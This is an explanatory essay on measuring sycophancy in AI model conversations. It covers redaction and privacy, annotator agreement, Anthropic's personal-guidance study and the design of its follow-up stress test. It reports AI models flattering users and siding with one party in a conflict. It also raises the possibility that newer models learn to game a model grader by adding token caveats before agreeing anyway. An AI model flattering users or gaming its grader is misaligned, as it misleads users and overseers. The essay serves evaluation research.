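Microsoft used a similar arrangement to study how people's use of its Bing Copilot assistant changed over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed 812,650 conversations from about 12,000 users and a separate sample of 175,061, all from April to September 2024. Automatic filters removed identifying details before the researchers received the data. The paper gives phone numbers, email addresses, ZIP codes, social security numbers and credit card numbers as examples. The list doesn't include names, but it is not exhaustive. Filters that removed only the listed details would leave the baker's message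 unchanged.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each conversation's purpose, its subject and whether the assistant had completed the user's task. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed files that contained only these labels and simple measurements such as sentence length. Every published result combines data from more than 200 users, while the ChatGPT study set a minimum of 100 for its occupation data. Such minimums protect users in published results but do not affect whether the labels are correct.

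To check the task-completion label, Hicke and Tomlinson read 300 WildChat conversations without seeing the model's labels. They chose equal numbers that the model had labelled completed, partly completed and not completed. The two researchers agreed on 62 percent of the conversations they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.25. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other. Many of the disagreements came from conversations without a real task, such as one where the user only said "Hi". The researchers therefore treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete the task was.

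The check used public conversations, so it couldn't show whether the filters had changed any labels on the Copilot data. The filters probably had little effect on labels such as "programming", because a missing phone number rarely hides the subject. The effect may be larger for a flattery label, which could depend on a single sentence.

### What redacted conversations still reveal

Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. If a redaction tool leaves in "the only bakery in PLACE", a neighbour could recognise the baker. Ruth would recognise the story even if the tool also removed the mention of the bakery.

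Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a model could infer about people from what was left. They used the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. A Llama model first flagged messages in which users stated such facts about themselves, for example "I am a single mom of two", and the researchers removed those messages. The same model then guessed each person's traits from their remaining messages:

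| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Model, first 5% of the history | Model, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% correct | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Age group | 40% | 43% | 52% |

The result for country is strong, especially because the model could name any country in the world. Redaction can't remove some of the clues, such as a Brazilian user's Portuguese, without translating the text. The results for gender and age are weaker. The model identified only half of the women correctly and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations often relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man.

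It is less certain how much of this the model inferred from style and subject. The paper's introduction says the researchers removed named entities such as places and organisations, but its methods section says they used named-entity recognition only to measure what people disclosed. If city names stayed in the text, guessing the country would have been much easier.

One of the two authors checked 100 outputs for each task, comparing the model's guesses about traits with the survey and the filter's decisions with the author's own labels. Zaman and Garimella report how often the guesses were right but not how many personal statements the filter missed. Using the same model to filter and to guess doesn't solve this, because the model could still use any statement the filter missed when guessing. The poor results for age suggest that few plain statements of age got through.

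The study also measured group traits rather than identity, and millions of people are young, male and Indian. A validator who reads one conversation would have much less information than a model with a whole history. The study did not test the greater risk in a single conversation, which is a rare combination of facts like the baker's.

### What happens to the labels

The most direct way to measure the effect of redaction is to label the same texts before and after it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) did this with a classifier and 445 scanned documents, covering only the sensitive parts of each page, and found that redaction barely changed the labels. An earlier study that used black boxes on the same collection found a loss of accuracy, which *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* attributes to larger or less targeted redactions. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool for text sent to language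 models, also reports little loss of usefulness in most cases.

These results are encouraging for broad categories but are weak evidence about flattery. A scanned invoice still looks like an invoice with the customer's name covered. The baker's conversation has the same subject in all four versions, but the correct flattery label is clear in only two.

Medical records are a closer comparison, because one detail can change the meaning of a note. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models that redact clinical notes, warns that mistakes can alter medically relevant facts and that researchers rarely measure this. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared redacted records with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Records redacted by clinicians by hand scored 0.93, while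 those redacted by Gemma 7B, a small language model, scored 0.07. Harmless rewording could explain some of that gap, but the model clearly changed far more than the identifiers.

People reading a redacted text may not notice that anything important is missing. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, a medical expert reviewed drug side-effect reports in which the tool had hidden words that weren't names. The expert judged whether clinically relevant information seemed to be missing, then saw the hidden words and judged again. A case like the baker's needs that second step, because the rewritten version reads like a complete account of an ordinary disagreement.

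Redaction can be especially misleading when the validators and the classifier read the same redacted text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are truly flattering, and redaction removes the deciding detail from 25 of them, so both label those 25 "not flattering". The validators recognise the other 75, and the classifier catches 69 of them. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 92 percent, although its true sensitivity is 69 percent. If it also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 other conversations, it flags 11.4 percent of all conversations. The correction formula, using the error rates from the redacted test, then gives a rate of 7.5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

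Redaction can also cause the opposite mistake. Deserved praise could look like flattery if redaction removed the fact that 60 customers had already signed up for the nurse's grooming service.

A research team could measure both effects on public or donated conversations by having one group label the originals and another label the redacted versions. A company could also run its classifier on both versions of its private conversations inside a restricted system and release only the number of labels that changed. Nobody would have to read the conversations to produce this count, although the classifier would have to process the unredacted text. The count would show how often redaction changes the classifier's label, but people would still have to read some of the changed cases to learn which label was right.

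### Details that identify people and explain the label

A judge of flattery needs much of the personal information in a conversation. Before removing any messages, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5 percent of the 1.24 million messages in their collection. The model sorted these disclosures into 20 categories. Jobs and education made up 25 percent, habits and lifestyle 19 percent, and moods and personality 12 percent. Personal identifiers and account credentials, the most obvious targets for redaction, together made up only 4 percent.

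Removing that 4 percent would rarely change a flattery label, but it would leave most of the personal information. If the rest were removed too, people would have more privacy, but the transcripts would lose the facts needed to tell deserved support from flattery, such as the nurse's savings or the baker's broken promise.

Careful replacement can preserve more of those facts. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), researchers reviewed redactions in tutoring transcripts and filled the gaps with plausible substitutes. In the baker's case, replacing names with roles and exact dates with intervals would preserve the evidence of the broken promise. A company could also change the bakery to another kind of shop, since his trade doesn't affect whether he deserved the praise. But a tool that makes such changes has to work out which facts matter to the label, and that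 is nearly as hard as labelling the conversation.

Even the best version would contain a story that Ruth could recognise. Zaman and Garimella recommend keeping redacted conversations in controlled systems and requiring readers to agree not to identify or profile anyone. At a company, a small authorised group would then read redacted transcripts under much the same restrictions as unredacted ones.

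## How far people agree on what counts as flattery

Even a reader with the unredacted transcript has to decide whether the assistant's praise was deserved. Careful readers can disagree about that, and when they do, a company has no agreed correct labels to test its classifier against.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a real study much like the nurse's. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to identify 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these guidance conversations. The rate was 25 percent for those about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so the rate for the rest works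 out to about 7 percent.

The classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Anthropic says staff refined the instructions and checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using feedback conversations that users had allowed them to review. Anthropic also warns that the graders may miscategorise conversations and refers readers to an appendix. The post itself doesn't give the size of the subset, an agreement rate or error rates by topic, so readers can't correct the 9 percent figure for grading errors.

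The sycophancy rate was 18 percent in conversations where people pushed back against Claude and 9 percent where they didn't. This difference follows partly from the criteria, because one of them is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that one when someone pushes back.

### What a full transcript leaves open

If the baker who texted his former fiancée had not mentioned his promise to his wife, Ruth, someone reading the whole conversation would find the assistant's sympathy reasonable. Ruth would disagree, but nobody can ask her for her view.

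Language models tend to side with the person describing a conflict. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced a set of tests called ELEPHANT, which draws partly on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to *ELEPHANT*, a later version of the paper, models given each side's account of the same conflict told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of cases. Because the two answers contradict each other, researchers can detect the sycophancy without settling the dispute. But private logs usually contain only one side, and a model that grades the reply has only the same one-sided account to go on as the model that wrote it.

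If a company told its classifier to treat any firm verdict on a one-sided account as sycophantic, the classifier would wrongly flag some answers. If a woman says that her husband takes her wages and reads her messages, an assistant that calls this controlling is probably right.

The judge can't check facts outside the conversation either, such as how many dog groomers already work in the nurse's town. Even a judge with all the facts would have no rule for how much warmth a risky but sensible plan deserves. Spiritual guidance may be the hardest case. If a user asks whether a dream about a dead grandmother was a message and the assistant says it may well have been, one reader will see flattery and another respect for the user's faith.

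### How well readers agree

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured agreement on flattery. Participants in their experiment discussed economic decisions, such as how to invest, with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated each chat from 1 (very critical of the user) to 9 (very flattering), and research assistants rated 160 of the same chats. The correlation between two research assistants' ratings was only 0.22, while the correlation between Claude's ratings and a research assistant's was 0.45.

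That 0.45 is close to the highest score Claude could have achieved. If two readers' errors are unrelated, even a perfect measure of what their ratings have in common would correlate with either reader's ratings at only √0.22, or 0.47. On a second scale, which rated how far the chatbot agreed with the user's position, the assistants' ratings correlated at 0.42, which puts the limit at 0.65. Claude reached only 0.30 on that scale, so it had much more room to improve. All these figures are rough because there were only 160 chats.

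Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit, but slowly. A common standard for a good measure is a reliability of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.22, reaching that standard would take about 14 raters per conversation, and few companies would let that many people read the same private conversation.

Readers agree much more often when the question is narrower. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses two simple labels. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, a model takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's opinion. The judge only has to compare the second reply with the first. One annotator agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88 of 100 examples (95 percent confidence interval about 80 to 93 percent).

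Those examples were also easier to label than private chats. A model wrote the opening exchanges, each reply was trimmed to its most revealing part, and the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-5 had placed clearly in one class or the other. A person still disagreed on 12, which suggests that even a simple label leaves some room for judgement.

Two other studies measured agreement between people on similar questions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) asked whether models that answer questions about images gave in to a user, and also what kind of drift had occurred in their reasoning. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked what stance a reply took towards a user's opinion, with a separate category for replies that only validated the user's emotions. Cheng and colleagues had people label broader behaviours, such as reassuring users without criticism. The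 kappas were:

| Question | Source | Among people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer give in? | *Talked Out of the Truth* | 0.87 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| What stance does the reply take? | *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* | Above 0.70 | Above 0.75 |
| Does the reply show a given socially sycophantic behaviour? | Cheng and colleagues | At least 0.63 | At least 0.65 |
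| What kind of drift occurred in the reasoning? | *Talked Out of the Truth* | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.48 |

The annotators in Cheng and colleagues' study were familiar with the project and had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, so people without that preparation would probably agree less.

The narrow labels also leave out much of what people mean by flattery. A label that requires a change of position would miss the nurse's conversation, as would Contrastive Anchor Probing.

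### The ceiling on validation

Disagreement between readers limits what any test of a classifier can show, and severely so for uncommon behaviour. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people labelled each of 300 replies for whether it suggested that the user had done something wrong. They agreed with each other 75 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched their majority label 81.5 percent of the time.

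If readers make mistakes independently and equally often in both directions, 75 percent agreement means that each reader is right about 86 percent of the time and the majority of three is right about 94 percent. GPT-4o's score then implies that it was right about as often as a single reader.

Suppose readers of that quality check a classifier that makes no mistakes at all, on conversations of which 10 percent are truly flattering:

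| Labels taken as correct | Share labelled flattering | Apparent sensitivity of the perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One reader's | 22% | 40% |
| Majority of three readers | 15% | 65% |

The single reader finds too much flattery because most of the conversations are innocent. The correction formula would then replace the classifier's accurate estimate of 10 percent with the reader's 22 percent. Real readers may make fewer mistakes in one direction than the other, but the example shows why one annotator's labels are not ground truth, even when they have read everything.

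A high agreement score can come from a very limited test. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a researcher and a model agreed about sycophancy in 18 of 19 conversations, with a kappa of 0.64. The researcher had found sycophancy in all but one of the 19, so the test provides almost no evidence about how often the model flags sycophancy where there is none. The paper describes the researcher's labels as an informed reference standard, not an objective truth.

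### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Another approach is to measure how a chatbot behaves without asking whether the user deserved the praise. The Social Sycophancy Scale, a questionnaire published in 2026, does this. Its developers drew up candidate items from dictionary definitions and earlier research, tried them on one group of participants, and tested revised versions on two more, 877 people in all. The final eight items cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. On two of them, the chatbot scores lower if respondents say it disagreed with the user's points or questioned the user's assumptions.

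In the second and third studies, participants rated some of the 838 conversations people had with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. The eight-item scale had good internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 in one study and 0.83 in the other. Alpha measures how consistent a person's answers are across the eight items. It can be high even when two people score the same conversation very differently, so it isn't comparable to a kappa.

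Three language models then rated all 838 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores of the two chatbots differed by:

| | People, second study | People, third study | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

The developers conclude that models can apply the scale as people do. The models' ratings did separate the two chatbots, and more sharply than people's did. But people rated the chatbots almost equally excited, while the models' excitement ratings differed by about two points. A model would produce this pattern if it first classified a chatbot as sycophantic and then scored every item to match. Comparing averages also doesn't show whether a model and a person would agree about a single conversation.

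The scale does not measure whether the agreement was justified, so an assistant that never questions a user who is right about everything would score high for uncritical agreement. Participants who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, so a high score may partly reflect warmth that nobody would want to remove.

### Noise, shared bias and faulty definitions

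Random disagreement does little harm to an average rating. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic, Claude's average flattery rating rose in all 30 kinds of decision, although readers barely agreed about individual chats. Random disagreement does more harm to a rate for uncommon behaviour, such as the single reader's 22 percent.

A bias that all the judges share doesn't average out, and their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two models judged the replies of AI tutors and disagreed about 530 of them. The researchers reviewed these and found 520 sycophantic, so nearly all the mistakes were sycophantic replies that one model had missed. They also reviewed 100 cases in which the models agreed, and found 10 sycophantic replies that both had missed. The researchers settled the labels by discussion, so the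 study doesn't show how often they would have agreed independently, and they may have shared a bias too.

Claude may instead be biased toward finding sycophancy. Anthropic has warned that Claude's open-ended descriptions can present ordinary agreement as sycophancy. The guidance classifier had the option of reporting no sycophancy, which should reduce the bias but may not remove it.

A faulty definition can make the measured rate of sycophancy wrong even if every judge applies the definition perfectly. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek labelled 6.7 percent of a small model's replies sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.3 percent of the same replies that way. One judge seems to have accepted hedged replies as long as they didn't endorse a false premise, while the other required them to refute it. GPT-4o-mini also made plain errors, marking some answers as both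 correct and endorsing the misconception.

Cheng and colleagues' results show how much the measured rate of flattery can depend on the definition. On open-ended requests for advice, models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 percent of replies, while people did so in 60 percent. Models therefore challenged users less than people did, but 90 percent would be hard to defend as a rate of undeserved agreement, because most human advice would fail the same test. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, point out that validation can be appropriate empathy and that the Reddit forum's verdicts are not objective moral truth. They also cite an earlier finding that two sycophancy tests ranked the same models in opposite orders.

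High agreement can't rule out a faulty definition, because all the judges received the same one. Evidence from outside the transcript can help test the definition. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people's choices with and without the chatbot. Its ordinary version was measurably sycophantic but on average moved people away from their initial leanings, so flattery doesn't necessarily mislead users. This effect was weaker where the chatbot was more flattering, so the ratings measure something that affects decisions.

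More specific instructions can also reduce disagreement. In *SyPS* (2026), annotators counted empathy as sycophancy only if the reply also validated the user's framing or conclusion. They agreed with a GPT-4-based judge on 86 percent of 500 replies to requests for advice, with a kappa of 0.73. Annotators could judge most of the nurse's case by answering smaller questions, such as whether the reply mentioned competitors or the risk to her savings. Whether leaving these out made the praise excessive would still be a matter of opinion.

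### Could errors explain the relationship gap?

The sycophancy rate was 25 percent in relationship conversations and about 7 percent elsewhere. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap, since the relationship figure comes from about 4,500 conversations. More frequent pushback explains very little of it. People pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations and in 15 percent on average elsewhere. If pushback raises the sycophancy rate from 9 to 18 percent, the six-point difference in pushback adds only about half a point to the sycophancy rate.

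Unequal error rates could create a false difference, but they would have to be very unequal. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 85 percent everywhere and a specificity of 97 percent outside relationships. The true rate outside relationships is then 4.9 percent, and the true rate for relationships depends on the specificity there:

| Specificity for relationships | True rate for relationships |
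|---|---|
| 97% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 86% | 15% |
| 80% | 7.7% |
| 78% | 4.8% |

The gap disappears only if the classifier wrongly flags about 22 percent of relationship conversations that contain no flattery, compared with 3 percent elsewhere. If its specificity on relationship conversations were 86 percent, about the accuracy of single readers judging whether a reply found fault with the user, the true rate would still be three times as high as elsewhere. The direction of the finding is therefore fairly credible, but its size is not, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell which row applies.

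Classifier error could explain the whole spirituality figure only if the error rate were even higher, with more than a third of innocent conversations wrongly flagged. That could happen if the classifier treated accepting a user's beliefs as a failure to push back. Cultural differences could have a similar effect, since people differ in how directly they expect a friend to criticise them. Many of the annotators in the validation studies were researchers on those studies, so their agreement is weak evidence of what users in other countries would consider flattery.

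Anthropic could test the relationship gap by having people read 50 flagged relationship conversations from feedback. About nine in ten flags would be correct if specificity were 97 percent, compared with about one in six if it were 78 percent. Flags in feedback may not be typical, but a difference that large should show up. The readers would need to be people who did not write the definition. If they counted sympathy for one side as flattery, as the classifier does, they would confirm its false flags.

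### Testing newer models on older models' failures

Anthropic used the findings to train its next models. It wrote synthetic conversations about relationships, containing the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate instance of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

To measure the result, Anthropic ran what it calls a stress test. It selected real feedback conversations about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It then gave newer models part of each conversation, with the assistant's side presented as their own writing (a technique called prefilling), and graded their next reply. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also had lower rates across personal guidance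 as a whole.

Prefilling makes the test hard, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. But selecting conversations in which older models failed favours newer ones. For example, two models might each flatter users in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with only 40 in common. In a test built from the older model's 100 failures, the older model would have a flattery rate of 100 percent and the newer one 40 percent, even though they flatter users equally often overall. The newer model's advantage is smaller if the failures came from many older models.

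Chance adds to the effect, because some of the flags that selected the conversations were probably false, and a model that flatters a user once may not do so on a second try. When Klem and Peters gave chatbots the same prompts three times, a model judge gave all three replies the same label in only 76 percent of cases. Even an unchanged model would therefore tend to look better when retested on conversations chosen for its bad replies. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is fair on this point only if that model also wrote new replies to the same openings.

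Using a model as the grader creates a separate problem. Claude graded the replies in training, and if it also graded the stress test, the new models may have scored better because they had learned which replies Claude grades as frank. A model could learn to add "I've only heard your side" before taking the user's side anyway, and a grader that credited the caveat would record an improvement. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, because so much else changes between models.

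Privacy rules allow a human check here because users shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic could ask several people to compare the older and newer models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one, and publish how often the readers agreed. It could also add randomly chosen conversations so that the test isn't limited to the older models' failures.
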